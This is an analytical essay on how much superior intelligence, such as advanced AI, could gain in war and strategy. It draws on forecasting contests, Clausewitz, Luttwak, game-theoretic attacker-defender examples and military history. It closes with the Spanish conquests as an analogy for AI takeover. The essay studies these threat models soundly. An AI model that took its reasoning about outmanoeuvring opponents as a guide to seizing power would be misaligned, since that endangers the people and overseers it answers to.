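Between the 1980s and 2003, Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 political and economic experts. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, beat most of the experts. This result became a standard argument against long-range political forecasting, but it was partly due to poor methods. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later ran tournaments that identified superforecasters, people whose predictions were consistently much better than average. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

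By that measure, better judgement made forecasts useful five times as far ahead. This did not take the vastly better measurements that the horizon formula might seem to require, because ordinary forecasters were still far from the limit set by chaos. They were making avoidable mistakes, such as ignoring how often similar events had happened before. A more capable AI could gain a lot by avoiding such mistakes before it reached that limit.

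In the Fragile Families Challenge, Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave 160 teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with thousands of facts about each family from a child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. In the results, published in 2020, the best models explained only about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. They barely beat a simple model that used four facts. More sophisticated analysis of the same data gained very little, though the contest can't show whether life is that unpredictable or the data left out what mattered.

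Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs tournaments that compare a team of the ten best AI bots with ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

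In the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, AI systems finished first, second and fifth. Hindustan Times reports that the questions included the price of oil, a hantavirus outbreak and limits on building data centres. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the forecasts extended only about four months ahead.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports a similar result from a test with frequently updated questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the test compares new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far are mostly the shortest ones. *The copier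 line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, finds that on questions where forecasters were shown market prices, none of them, human or AI, clearly beat those prices.

Evidence over longer periods is scarce. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts in a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity performed about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The result is little evidence about AI, and Hindustan Times notes that good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a proper test over several years.

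Forecasters in these contests mostly estimate how likely an event such as a blockade is, but a strategist has more use for knowing how a rival would respond to it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI did much worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers expect gradual improvement but think AI is still behind the best superforecasters. Conditional forecasts can also mislead, because a rival that faces a blockade may already have been preparing for war. If it later attacked, the blockade might not be the cause. To study the difference between conditional and causal forecasts, the institute uses the strategy game Freeciv. Researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on, which no government can do in a real crisis.

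AI's progress so far looks mostly like better execution. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, an essay by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, says that AI's main advantage is speed and capacity, and that it can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters to learn the Pope's travel plans. A person with enough time and a translator could have done both.

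### Plans that work with a short horizon

Some plans need very little prediction. Robust plans work reasonably well in many possible futures. The convoys of 1917, for example, protected ships without anyone having to know where each submarine would be. Adaptive plans specify in advance what to do if conditions change. Palmer describes how meteorologists run many slightly different forecasts to estimate the chance of extreme weather, and how relief agencies send supplies once that chance passes a preset level. Meteorologists can also tell from the spread of the forecasts when the weather is unusually predictable, so that people can safely plan further ahead.

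Correcting failures quickly matters most when a plan has many steps. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success and one failure ruins the plan, the plan works about 35% of the time. If the planner can notice each failure and retry that step once with the same odds, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole plan about 90%. That improvement requires timely reports and spare resources, but not a new idea or a longer forecast.

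A short prediction horizon therefore favours better execution of known strategies wherever people's reactions decide the result. It works against new strategies that depend on a long chain of precise reactions, but it limits new methods that depend on stable facts much less. In March 1940, when nobody could have said which countries would still be fighting in 1945, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a small amount of uranium-235 could produce an enormously powerful bomb.

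## How an opponent limits what a clever plan can gain

An enemy who discovers or guesses a plan will try to spoil it. Meteorologists don't have this problem, because forecasting a storm doesn't change its course.

### Clausewitz on reaction and friction

In *On War*, written mostly in the 1820s, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz argued that war differs from other skilled work mainly because a commander acts "against a living and reacting force" rather than on lifeless material, as a builder does. He thought war was closer to business competition than to any art or science.

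Clausewitz argued that the enemy's reaction "opposes anything like a regular plan". A theory can describe types of situation, but the commander has to judge each reaction individually as it happens, and with poor information. Clausewitz also observed that each side knows its own position but learns of the enemy's only through unreliable reports, and that people tend to overestimate an opponent's strength. Both sides therefore often wait when one of them could attack. A planner with better judgement would notice more of these chances and so make better use of a known option.

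Clausewitz used the word "friction" for everything that separates real war from war on paper. "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult", he wrote. Fog can stop a battery from firing at the right moment, and rain can turn a battalion's three-hour march into an eight-hour one. A battalion consists of many people, and any of them can cause a delay. A determined general can force an army through these obstacles, but doing so wears the army out.

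Machines would remove some friction, since they don't get tired or frightened, but they would still break down and get stuck in mud. Clausewitz also believed that nobody could learn to handle friction from theory. He compared a good theorist to a swimming teacher who demonstrates strokes on dry land. He wrote that theorists who had never been in the water themselves could teach only what everyone already knows, which is how to walk. An AI system trained only on histories and simulations would start a war with no firsthand experience of friction.

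Intelligence still matters against an opponent. Clausewitz concluded that because rules fail, more depends on the commander's talent, especially in the highest ranks. He found it easier to make a theory of tactics than of strategy, because fighting a battle is largely physical, while using a victory depends on how it changes people's motives. If he was right, machines should surpass people at tactics first, as they did in StarCraft and Dota.

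### Luttwak on success and surprise

In *Strategy*, a talk on his book of the same name, Edward Luttwak (2002) claims that success in war provokes the reaction that undoes it. A business with a good product can usually do better by selling more of it, but an army that keeps repeating a winning formula will reach what he, following Clausewitz, calls a culminating point, and then start to fail. Its victories push beaten enemies to look for allies and make neutral states afraid of being next. Luttwak's examples include Hitler, whose army won almost every battle. Once it was fighting both the Russians and the Americans, he says, no amount of tactical skill would have been enough.

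The same thing can happen to a weapon. Luttwak imagines an antitank weapon so good that no countermeasure works. Enemies would stop using tanks, leaving the weapon with nothing to hit. Hood (2020) reports in *The Logic of War and Peace*, a review of Luttwak's book, that Luttwak thinks technical advances usually bring only a short advantage, so less remarkable equipment stays useful for longer. Luttwak also warns that forces with uniform equipment share the same weaknesses. An army run by many copies of one AI system would face this danger, because a trick that beat one copy would probably beat them all.

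But an enemy that gives up its tanks also loses everything it used them for. *The Great Race*, a study of naval guns and armour between 1840 and 1890, describes how navies kept countering heavier guns with thicker armour and then building heavier guns to pierce it, until their fleets reached a technological dead end. By 1870, though, the wooden ship of the line was obsolete. These countermeasures restored a balance only among navies that could afford them.

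Luttwak's theory is also hard to test, because he doesn't specify where the culminating point lies. After any defeat it is easy to say the loser went too far, yet Rome kept most of its conquests for centuries. In a foreword, the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute asks where policy fits in if war follows a logic of its own. Governments can choose to stop, as Prussia did in 1866, when Otto von Bismarck persuaded the king to take no territory from defeated Austria. Austria then stayed neutral when Prussia fought France in 1870.

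Luttwak says that stopping in the middle of a success takes "enormous, cold, calculating intellect". Claremont Review of Books' *China and Strategic Paradox* applies his argument to China, whose growing strength should drive other countries into coalitions against it. A state could in theory grow stronger without alarming others, but great powers rarely manage it. A more capable planner might succeed this way without using a new method.

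Surprise is the usual way to escape the enemy's reaction. Luttwak describes an army that can reach its objective by a good road or a bad one. The bad road may be the better choice because the enemy is less likely to guard it. In his view, surprise briefly suspends the whole difficulty of strategy, since war against an enemy who isn't reacting is "mere administration".

Taking a bad road to surprise the enemy tires soldiers and wears out vehicles, and secrecy gets in the way of preparation. When the United States tried to rescue its diplomats from Iran in 1980, strict security had kept the army, air force and marine units from rehearsing together, and the raid failed. Surprise is worthwhile only if it weakens the enemy's response more than it weakens the attack. If the attempt at surprise fails, the attacker may be worse off than if it had never tried. In July 1943 Germany sent about 2,000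 tanks against the Soviet lines around Kursk, but Soviet intelligence had discovered the plan, and the Soviets had prepared deep minefields and antitank defences.

A more intelligent attacker could reduce these disadvantages by inventing more convincing lies and coordinating complicated operations with less confusion. A method that nobody has thought of before could avoid some of them altogether, because the attacker doesn't have to take a bad road if the enemy doesn't know that a good one exists.

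### A worked game

A small game shows how much an opponent can limit an attacker. The attacker chooses between attacks A and B. The defender has the resources to prepare for only one of them and chooses which. Neither sees the other's choice in advance. The table gives the attacker's chance of success.

| | Defender prepares for A | Defender prepares for B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.3 | 0.9 |
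| Attack B | 0.8 | 0.2 |

An attacker who always chose A would soon face a defender who always prepared for it, and would succeed only 30% of the time. Always choosing B would be worse. The attacker therefore needs a mixed strategy. If it chooses A with probability *p*, its chance of success is

- 0.3*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*) = 0.8 − 0.5*p* when the defender prepares for A
- 0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.7*p* when the defender prepares for B

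Raising *p* lowers the first figure and raises the second. The attacker guarantees the most by setting *p* = 1/2, which makes both 0.55. The defender can hold the attacker to 0.55 by preparing for A with probability 7/12, so 0.55 is the value of the game. Against a defender who does this, the attacker fails 45% of the time, however intelligent it is.

Intelligence helps more when the defender makes mistakes. If the defender splits its preparations evenly between A and B, attack A succeeds 60% of the time and attack B 50%, so an attacker who notices this can choose A every time.

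The attacker gains far more if it can predict each choice. If the defender divides its preparations evenly but in a pattern the attacker can read, the attacker's chance of success is 0.8 or 0.9 each time, for an average of 0.85. The defender can prevent this by choosing at random, but randomizing doesn't help if the attacker can watch the preparations being made. Better execution can also help the attacker: if faster units and better supplies add 0.1 to every entry in the table, the value rises to 0.65 whatever the defender chooses.

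Now suppose the attacker invents attack C, which succeeds 70% of the time whichever preparation the defender has made. The attacker can use C every time, and the value of the game rises to 0.70. Eventually the defender learns a counter that reduces C's success rate to 10%, but using it leaves A and B undefended.

| | Prepares for A | Prepares for B | Prepares for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
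| Attack B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Attack C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

An attacker who keeps using only C can now fall to 0.1, far below what it had before the invention, which is a small-scale example of Luttwak's culminating point. The attacker does best by using each attack a third of the time, which gives it 0.60 whatever the defender prepares for. The defender does best by preparing for A half the time, B a third of the time and C a sixth of the time.

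The new method added 0.15 before the defender could counter it and 0.05 afterwards. The smaller gain remains because any effort to stop C leaves the defender more exposed to A and B. A new method is therefore most valuable before the enemy can counter it, but it can keep some value afterwards.

In July 1943 British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped clouds of aluminium strips, codenamed Window, which filled German radar screens with false echoes. The British lost only 12 of the 791 bombers on the first raid, about 1.5%. German night defences soon recovered by using looser fighter tactics and radar on a different frequency. In March 1944 the British lost 95 of the 795 bombers they sent to Nuremberg, about 12%, though moonlight and clear skies also helped the German fighters.

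Window was a known method by the definition used here, because specialists on both sides had already thought of it. Each side had held back from using it for fear that the other would copy it. It still worked as attack C does in the game, because the Germans had no defence ready against it. A known option can therefore surprise an enemy almost as well as an unknown one if the enemy hasn't prepared for it.

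### When one side invents faster

The attacker might also keep inventing new methods. Suppose it introduces one as good as C every 12 months, and the defender takes three months to answer each one. The attacker then gets 0.70 for three months of the year and about 0.60 for the other nine, an average of 0.625. If it could introduce a new method every three months, it would get 0.70 all the time, because each new method would arrive just as the defender had learned to answer the last one.

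This is the best case for new strategies against a capable opponent, and the lead in speed doesn't have to be large. Luttwak says the great commanders each had some new idea and moved "a little bit faster, not terribly faster" than others. But the attacker in the game still loses 30% of the time, and only a better kind of method would change that. The calculation also assumes that good ideas don't become harder to find. The defender might also find one defence that works against many methods, such as spreading out its forces, or invent new methods of its own.

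Having several old methods can also help an attacker after the defender has learned to counter each one. Suppose the attacker has *k* methods, each of which succeeds 80% of the time if the defender hasn't prepared for it and 10% if it has. If the defender can prepare for only one at a time, the attacker's chance of success when both sides play optimally is 0.8 − 0.7/*k*, which is 0.45 with two methods and 0.73 with ten. A side with many known methods can therefore do well without inventing another, because the defender can't prepare for them all at once. The advantage shrinks if the defender can use several counters together.

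### Weisiger on the limits of genius

Weisiger uses the idea of mixed strategies, in which players randomize their choices, to argue that genius has limits in war. Opponents learn to avoid being predictable, he says, so even a perfect intelligence would lose "a significant portion of the time". He also says that war has no perfect strategies or tactics. Chess has a perfect strategy in principle because both players can see the whole board, but commanders hide their choices. An AI commander might also have blind spots that a determined enemy could find, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues did with the Go program KataGo.

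The argument shows that a superior planner would sometimes lose, but not how often. The 0.55 came from the numbers in the first table. Other numbers would give 0.95, and the attacker would still have no perfect strategy.

Weisiger argues that in ground combat, modern firepower destroys forces that gather in one place, so defenders spread out, hide, combine different kinds of weapons and give up territory to gain time. An AI system that could simulate all this might find the attack with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy. Weisiger accepts that AI working at superhuman speed could fight in ways people can't, for example with swarms of drones. But he argues that both sides in Ukraine have answered drones with jamming and netting, and that no weapon survives for long against a well-armed opponent. An army that relied on AI would have to keep replacing its equipment, so the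 speed of its factories would limit what it could do. He expects AI to widen the gap between advanced and unprepared armies more than the gap between advanced ones.

Nuclear weapons further limit what a clever plan can gain, because they are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, and one successful strike could do intolerable damage. Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine a rational government trying to destroy a rival's nuclear forces under those conditions.

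Even a complete victory on the battlefield might not give the winner political control. The United States had ample military strength in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. Weisiger doubts that an AI could write any message that would persuade people to act against their core interests. People who suspected they were hearing AI propaganda might resist an occupation even more strongly.

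Much of this depends on the options being largely known. A defender with a mixed strategy divides its efforts among the attacks it knows about, and can't prepare for one it doesn't know exists. A "well-prepared defense" is likewise prepared for particular kinds of attack. Weisiger concedes that nobody can predict exactly what a new wonder weapon would look like, but after discussing those already proposed, he says that similar limits probably apply to the rest. His main historical example, the German victory of 1940, doesn't test this assumption, because the French already knew of the Ardennes route.

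He also assumes that rivals will adapt in time. The war in Ukraine is good evidence for this when both sides can study captured weapons and respond within months. It is weaker evidence when one side develops methods many times faster than the other. Having to manufacture new hardware for each method would slow the faster side, but would slow software attacks much less.

The nuclear argument is strong today, and Geist's work on uncertainty supports it. But it depends on arsenals remaining easier to hide than to find, and Weisiger himself lists a system that locates an enemy's arsenal among the possible wonder weapons. His argument about political control depends least on a fixed list of options. Clausewitz similarly wrote that a defeated state often sees its defeat as a passing evil that later politics may repair. This argument matters less if the attacker only wants to sink a fleet or take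 an empty island.

### Can a machine work out what the enemy is doing?

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, make a more basic objection to AI command. They argue that command requires abduction, while machine learning relies on induction, and that one can't replace the other. Induction means drawing a general rule from many cases. Abduction means inferring the explanation that best accounts for the evidence, as a doctor does when diagnosing a disease from its symptoms. The Duke of Wellington described the business of war in similar terms, as guessing what was on the other side of the hill. If Hunter and Bowen are right, more data or computing power would not make AI much use for command, whether tactical or strategic.

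Hunter and Bowen were writing about narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. They say in a note that general AI exists only in science fiction and that no known research programme could lead to it. The "never" in their title is therefore a prediction about narrow AI. The journal received their article in November 2022, four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and accepted it the following July.

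Later systems give reasons to doubt it. A model may learn by induction from enormous amounts of text and still reason in other ways once trained, much as people learn from experience and then form explanations. Medical diagnosis is a standard example of abduction. In 2024 Peter Brodeur, Adam Rodman and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview 143 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and its list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in about 78% of them. The forecasting bots that nearly matched professionals on Metaculus in summer 2026 also had to interpret incomplete news about unfamiliar events.

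The biggest hurdle Hunter and Bowen identify is undecidability, which means that no algorithm can solve every case of certain problems. Human generals have no method that solves every case either, so this hurdle doesn't distinguish machines from people.

However, neither diagnosis nor forecasting tests abduction against an enemy who can plant false evidence. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 70% chance that an enemy tank division is withdrawing, a 20% chance that it is preparing to attack and a 10% chance that it has faulty equipment. Then the division's radios go silent. If the chance of silence is 10% in a withdrawal, 80% before an attack and 50% with faulty equipment, Bayes' rule raises the probability of an attack from 20% to about 57%. A computer can do this easily. But the division may be a decoy made of a few radio trucks, and the calculation can't reveal that unless somebody has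 included it among the possible explanations.

Thinking of the missing explanation is the hard part of abduction, and people often fail at it too. In 1944 double agents and false radio traffic convinced German intelligence that a large army was waiting in south-east England to invade the Pas de Calais. German commanders still expected the main attack there after the Allies had landed in Normandy.

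## Where new ways of fighting came from

To fight in a new way, an army needs an idea, technology that makes the idea workable, an organisation able to carry it out, and a chance to test it. A more intelligent planner could supply ideas, but could do much less about a shortage of engines, trained officers or time for exercises. What past innovators lacked is therefore some evidence of how much extra intelligence would have helped them.

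### Napoleon's corps

Most European armies of the 18th century marched and fought as one body. They moved slowly and could rarely force an unwilling enemy into battle. Napoleon split his army into corps of roughly 15,000 to 30,000 men, each with its own infantry, cavalry, artillery and staff. A corps could march by its own road, feed itself from the surrounding country and hold off a larger force until nearby corps arrived. In autumn 1805 seven corps converged on the Danube, got behind an Austrian army at Ulm and forced it to surrender.

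French officers had known for decades that an army could advance in separate columns and reunite before a battle. Pierre de Bourcet, an 18th-century staff officer, had described how to do it, and French generals of the 1790s commanded divisions that combined infantry, cavalry and guns. The organisation needed to use these methods was harder to come by. The Revolution had brought conscription and opened senior ranks to talented men of any background, and Napoleon then had about two years to train his army in camps along the Channel coast.

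Napoleon's enemies caught up by reforming their own armies. Austria formed corps in 1809, and in 1813 the allied commanders agreed to avoid battle with Napoleon himself and attack his marshals instead. They beat him at Leipzig that October.

### Infiltration tactics, 1917–18

On the western front, attackers could often capture the enemy's first trenches, but the defender's reserves came up by train while the attackers were still crossing broken ground on foot. After a bombardment of several days, the defender also knew where to send those reserves. The German method of 1917–18 began with a bombardment of only a few hours, aimed at guns and headquarters as well as trenches. Small groups with light machine guns, grenades and flamethrowers then went round the strongpoints, leaving them to later troops.

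Soldiers in several armies had thought of parts of the infiltration tactics Germany used in 1918. André Laffargue, a French captain, wrote a pamphlet on similar attacks in 1915. The Russian general Aleksei Brusilov used short bombardments and specially trained assault troops in 1916. By then, a German unit under Captain Willy Rohr had been experimenting for a year. Germany's advantage was the chance to test the method in battle and the time to teach it afterwards. It attacked this way at Riga in September 1917, issued a manual in January 1918 and spent the winter retraining dozens of divisions, some of them freed by Russia's collapse.

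On 21 March 1918 German guns fired more than a million shells in five hours. Within two weeks the infantry had advanced up to 40 miles, after three years in which months of fighting had often gained only a few. But better tactics didn't make up for a strategy with no clear plan for using a breakthrough. The Germans ran out of supplies and fresh troops before they could take the railway junction at Amiens, and they had lost about 240,000 men.

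### Aircraft carriers

Britain was the first to have aircraft carriers and the idea of launching attacks from them. In July 1918 seven fighters from HMS *Furious* destroyed two German airships at their base. But the new Royal Air Force had taken over naval aircraft that April, and for most of the next two decades the navy had limited control over aircraft design and the careers of aircrew.

The US Navy did more testing. War games at the Naval War College in the 1920s suggested that a carrier's power depended on how many aircraft it could launch in one strike. Captain Joseph Reeves, who had worked on the games, took command of the fleet's aircraft in 1925 and applied the lesson to the carrier USS *Langley*. He roughly tripled the number of aircraft the ship could operate, to 42, by parking them on the deck and landing them in quicker succession. In a 1929 exercise, the carrier *Saratoga* left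 the main fleet and launched a mock attack on the Panama Canal. In a February 1932 exercise, two carriers launched a surprise mock attack on Pearl Harbor on a Sunday morning.

Carriers were still limited in the 1920s because their aircraft couldn't carry heavy enough weapons far enough to seriously threaten a battleship at sea. By the late 1930s they could. Japan's contribution was to combine six carriers into a single striking force in 1941. The attack on Pearl Harbor that December was a shock, although American officers had practised such an attack nine years earlier.

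### France in 1940

Karl-Heinz Frieser, a German military historian, gives the balance of forces in *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (1995):

| | Germany | France and its allies |
|---|---|---|
| Divisions | 135 | 151 |
| Tanks | 2,439 | 4,204 |
| Artillery pieces | 7,378 | About 14,000 |
| Combat aircraft ready at the front | 2,589 | 1,453 |

Each side had at least about three million men. Many French tanks had thicker armour and better guns than the German ones, but few had good radios, and France spread a large share of them among its infantry. Germany put its tanks into ten armoured divisions and sent seven of them through the Ardennes.

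A French exercise in 1938 had estimated that the Germans could cross the Ardennes and reach the river Meuse in 60 hours, and they took 57. French commanders thought the Germans would then need several more days to bring up heavy artillery before crossing the river. But General Heinz Guderian's troops crossed at Sedan on 13 May, the fourth day, using massed air attacks in place of the artillery. That evening the local French commander released tanks and infantry for a counterattack, but they didn't move until the next morning, when German tanks were already across.

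The plan was still a gamble. The main armoured group had more than 41,000 vehicles and only four routes through the hills. According to Frieser, a traffic jam stretched back about 250 kilometres, and few Allied bombers attacked it. Franz Halder, the German army's chief of staff, said he would stick with the plan even if it had only a 10% chance of success. German generals expected to lose a long war, which made accepting such odds less reckless than it sounds.

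Frieser also argues that blitzkrieg ("lightning war") wasn't a doctrine Germany had worked out beforehand. German soldiers seldom used the word, the arms industry was preparing for a long war, and only 16 of the army's 157 divisions were fully motorised. After Sedan, Guderian drove for the coast faster than his superiors wanted, and they twice ordered the tanks to halt. German leaders decided they had discovered a method only after they had won. They planned the 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union around it, and the invasion failed.

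Frieser's argument does not imply that the victory was an accident. The German army had long used its manuals to teach junior officers to act without waiting for orders, and Guderian had campaigned for concentrated tank forces in the 1930s. France had access to the same ideas and had more tanks, but its army took hours to make decisions that German officers made in minutes.

### Ideas that look obvious once they have worked

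People can easily find a forerunner for any successful innovation because they know what to look for. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups different endings. People who were told an ending rated it as more likely than people who weren't told one did, and thought the facts pointing towards it were more relevant.

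The same bias affects military history. Someone reading a pamphlet on tank attacks in 1930 would also have read Giulio Douhet, an Italian general who predicted that bombing cities would quickly break a nation's will to fight, and J. F. C. Fuller, a British officer who expected tanks to do most of the fighting with little help from infantry. Both men were respected but largely wrong. A good idea could be in print for years while nobody could reliably tell it from the bad ones.

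Choosing the right idea counts as better execution under the definition used here, but it is hard, and a more intelligent planner might do it much better. Hindsight makes a vague suggestion look like a usable plan, so a paragraph in a pamphlet is weak evidence that experts considered the idea an option. The mock attack on Pearl Harbor in 1932 and the French exercise of 1938 are much stronger evidence.

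### Millennium Challenge 2002

A military exercise can also leave a record of what each side knew before the result was clear. In July and August 2002 the US military held Millennium Challenge, which the National Security Archive (2024) says cost $250 million. Blue, a US force, faced Red, the forces of a fictional commander who held disputed islands in the Gulf. Blue tested a concept called rapid decisive operations, which relied on superior information. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red. His report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), stayed secret until the Pentagon released parts of it in 2024.

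Van Riper assumed that Blue could intercept his electronic communications, so he sent his most sensitive messages by courier, had control towers signal to aircraft with flashing lights, and gave his officers general instructions that they could follow without further contact. When Blue issued an ultimatum and moved a second group of amphibious ships into the Gulf, he concluded that Blue was about to attack, so he struck first with aircraft, ships and missiles together.

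The controllers ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper says they chose the figure so that Blue would have enough ships left to continue. A retired naval officer who assessed the simulation's results thought the losses were much heavier. He then learned that a fault had prevented Blue from shooting down air-launched missiles. When he removed every hit by those missiles, the total fell by one ship.

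Blue had most of the information it needed to expect the attack. Its intelligence summary of 15 July noted that Red was training to hit a valuable ship with sea-launched and air-launched weapons at almost the same time. Red's aircraft rehearsed on 26 July, and Blue didn't react. Blue's database described how Red sent its orders, but the exercise's intelligence staff assumed that Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones once its main communications were gone. Van Riper said in a 2024 article in The Spokesman-Review, "We looked for their weakness and put our strength against it."

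Van Riper was a participant with a grievance, and the exercise was less conclusive than its reputation suggests. War on the Rocks traces that reputation partly to Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *Blink*. The rules had let Blue's fleet enter the Gulf unopposed before play began, which protected it on the way but also put it within Red's reach. From 29 July the controllers dictated many of Red's moves, so nobody found out whether Van Riper could have kept winning once Blue had adapted.

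### Biddle on how armies use what they have

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that how armies use their troops and weapons in battle, which he calls force employment, explains results better than numbers or technology. He calls the most effective form the modern system, which armies worked out during the First World War. Attackers spread out, use cover, move in small independent groups, and advance while other weapons fire to keep the enemy under cover. Defenders hide, arrange their positions in depth, and keep reserves to meet a breakthrough. German infiltration tactics were an early version of this system.

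Biddle found that in wars between states since 1900, the side with more soldiers won only about half the time. He also compared the German offensive of March 1918 with the British attack near Caen in July 1944. The Germans broke through with hardly any advantage in technology and only slightly more divisions on the western front. The British attacked with three armoured divisions after about 2,000 aircraft had bombed the German lines. They controlled the air and had far more tanks, but they attacked on a narrow front against a deep defence. They gained about seven miles and lost more than 300 tanks.

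Biddle used a computer simulation of a 1991 Gulf War battle in which American armoured cavalry had destroyed an Iraqi brigade almost without loss. When the simulated Iraqis dug in properly and posted lookouts, American losses rose sharply, although neither side's weapons had changed. Biddle concludes that better weapons mainly increase the losses of armies that don't use the modern system, his term for tactics based on cover, dispersion and combined arms.

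An army's skill is easiest to recognise after it has won. To reduce this problem, Biddle looks at specific behaviour, such as the depth of a defence, that historians can check without knowing the result. His theory includes one very important new method, the modern system, but implies that most of the gains over the following century came from carrying it out well. Many armies have failed to do so because it takes long training and because dictators often fear officers who act on their own initiative. Software that coordinated small units could help with training, but a dictator might not trust it either.

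Biddle applied the theory to Ukraine in a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, *Back in the Trenches*. Tank losses in Ukraine were heavy, but Germany lost more tanks in 1943 than it had owned at the start of that year. He estimated that Ukrainian artillery caused about eight casualties per 100 shells, a gradual improvement on three in the Second World War and two in the First. Results also varied while the technology stayed much the same. In September 2022 Ukraine recaptured a large area near Kharkiv, where the Russian line was thin, but in 2023 it struggled against deep minefields and trenches in the south.

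### Military revolutions and drones

Other writers think war sometimes changes much more abruptly. In *Cavalry to Computer* (1994), the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich counted ten military revolutions since the 14th century, including Napoleon's and the arrival of nuclear weapons. Each combined new technology, working systems built from it, new ways of operating and a changed organisation. These revolutions often increased military effectiveness tenfold or more.

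In *The Dynamics of Military Revolution* (2001), MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray distinguish military revolutions from smaller "revolutions in military affairs". Military revolutions, such as the French Revolution and the Industrial Revolution, transform whole societies, and no general staff can plan or control them. Within them, armed forces can deliberately create the smaller kind by combining tactics, organisation and technology.

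Biddle agrees with these writers that technology achieves little without new methods and organisation. They disagree about whether anything since 1918 has changed land warfare as much as the modern system did, and drones are the current test case.

Eric Schmidt and Greg Grant argued in *The Dawn of Automated Warfare* (2025) that a new kind of war is beginning in Ukraine. Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has a business interest in drones. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute estimated in February 2025 that small drones caused 60–70% of the damage to Russian equipment, though 60–80% of Ukraine's explosive first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. They also found that drones work best with artillery. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote in March 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the success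 rate of first-person-view drone attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%.

These figures postdate Biddle's 2023 article and weaken its claim that little had changed. Because drones watch the front constantly, either side can hit a single vehicle many kilometres behind the line, so massing tanks for an attack has become extremely dangerous. More artillery fired more slowly could not have had the same effect. But soldiers have responded by taking the methods of the modern system further. Many of the Russian troops who entered Pokrovsk in autumn 2025 came on foot in groups of two or three, slipping between thinly held Ukrainian positions much as Rohr's men had slipped through enemy lines.

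The change at sea is clearer. Ukraine lost most of its navy early in the war, yet it used missiles and remote-controlled explosive boats to drive Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of the western Black Sea. Italian sailors had crippled the British cruiser *York* with explosive boats in 1941, but they had to steer close to the target and jump off. Satellite links let Ukrainian operators attack from hundreds of kilometres away, as often as their factories could supply boats. Experts would already have known of the tactic, but until recently nobody could have used it on this scale.

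### Mexico and Peru

The Spanish conquests of the 16th century are the usual comparison for a contest between people and a far more capable opponent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that if only one country had superintelligence, it could overpower its rivals as completely as the conquistadors overpowered the Aztecs. The comparison is brief, and whether it holds depends on why the Spanish won.

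Weapons explain part of it. Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012) reproduces a passage by the historian Matthew Restall, who thinks guns mattered little because they were few, slow to load and useless when the powder got damp. The steel sword was far more important, since a Spaniard could fight for hours with one and suffer only light wounds. Armour made less difference than many people assume. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo notes in his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth because it was more comfortable and nearly as good.

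Disease aided the Spanish conquests partly through its political effects. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1520, after its people had driven the Spanish out and before the final siege. It also killed many of the Spaniards' allies. In Peru, an epidemic, probably smallpox, killed the Inca ruler and his heir, and two of the ruler's surviving sons fought a civil war that was ending as Francisco Pizarro arrived.

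Local allies did most of the fighting in Mexico. In *Native conquistadors*, the archaeologist David Carballo (2021) says the people of Tlaxcala, who had resisted the Aztecs for decades, provided tens of thousands of experienced warriors, local knowledge, food and a place to retreat to. Kokotajlo puts native allies at 98% of Cortés's army. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, Dyck (2024) therefore calls it misleading to ask how a few Spaniards defeated huge empires. One of the historians he reviews describes the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger war among the region's peoples. Restall now thinks even the phrase "native allies" is too centred on the Spanish, because local leaders often arranged the alliances for their own purposes.

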